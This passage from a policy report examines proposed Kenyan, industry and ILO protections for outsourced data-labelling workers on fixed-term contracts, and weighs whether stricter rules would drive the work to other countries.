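Critics say the outsourcing clauses in the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024, introduced in the Senate, would protect client companies from claims by an outsourcing firm's employees. President William Ruto told a public meeting in December 2024 that the government had already changed the law so that nobody would take such companies to court again, but the Senate was still considering the bill. Parliament passed a different act with almost the same name that month, but it mainly concerned other business rules, including how much capital banks must hold. It is unclear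 whether the Senate's bill had advanced any further by late 2026.

The bill would affect both fixed-term and permanent employees of outsourcing firms, but would have little effect on freelancers. It wouldn't change the rules on renewing contracts. It would mainly limit workers to claims against the outsourcing firm, which would be worth little if the firm had gone into liquidation.

Collective agreements could help fixed-term employees sooner. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that a Kenyan court has confirmed the right of outsourced workers to join unions and benefit from collective agreements at their workplace. Such an agreement could include severance for non-renewal or a permanent job after a certain number of contracts. Workers would first have to get an employer to negotiate one, and Sama never recognised an independent union.

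The Data Labelers Association's code of conduct is still a proposal. It could cover both employees and freelancers, since the association's members include people who find work on platforms. But a code binds only the companies that sign it, and a firm could meet a requirement for employment contracts by issuing three-month ones.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, has been negotiating a convention on platform work. Delegates agreed in June 2025 that it should be binding and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. It would bind only the countries that ratify it. The draft covers both employees and freelancers who work through digital platforms. That would include a labeller on Remotasks, but probably not someone on a fixed-term contract in an outsourcing firm's office, unless the firm itself counted as a platform.

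ILO Convention 158, from 1982, calls for safeguards against employers using fixed-term contracts to avoid protection from dismissal. Uganda has ratified it, but Kenya has not.

### Would stricter rules move the jobs?

Employers argue that if one country makes workers more expensive or harder to dismiss, clients will send the work elsewhere. Kenya's government seems to take this argument seriously. In *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, Gathimba (2026) writes that the government has effectively sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs.

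The argument is plausible for data work, because a client can send images to a new supplier in hours. But the cost depends heavily on what the rule requires. In the earlier example of a firm that might lose its project in any month, guaranteeing a full year's wages raised the cost of each billable month by about half, which few outsourcing firms could absorb. Where the firm could make people redundant cheaply, yearly contracts raised its costs by less than 2% of the annual wage. A client would be unlikely to change countries for that alone.

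Some evidence suggests that disputes with workers can drive jobs away. After the Kenyan lawsuits, Meta's contractors moved moderation for African markets to Ghana, where moderators complained to journalists of similar conditions. The timing supports the employers' case, but the lawsuits concerned union-busting, trauma and unfair dismissal. No Kenyan law had limited fixed-term contracts, so the move can't show how clients would react to such a limit.

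Kenya has weak rules on repeated short contracts, but Meta still ended its labelling contract with Sama there in 2026. The Philippines has one of the world's largest outsourcing industries despite decades of rules that favour regular employment. Its experience and English-speaking workforce may outweigh the cost of those rules for employers, who have also found ways around some of them.

Spain's reform is a better test of what happens when a country restricts temporary contracts, although it covered the whole economy. The share of employees on temporary contracts fell from about a quarter in 2021 to about a sixth in 2023. Total employment grew over the same period, but the economy was also recovering from the pandemic. Some of the new permanent jobs were intermittent, with unpaid gaps. The reform therefore doesn't seem to have destroyed jobs on a large scale, but it's less clear how much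 it steadied people's pay.

Data work would be less likely to relocate if the rule applied to the client rather than to one country's outsourcing firms. A technology company that had to pay for three months' notice wherever it bought labelling would save nothing on notice by moving a project from Nairobi to Accra.
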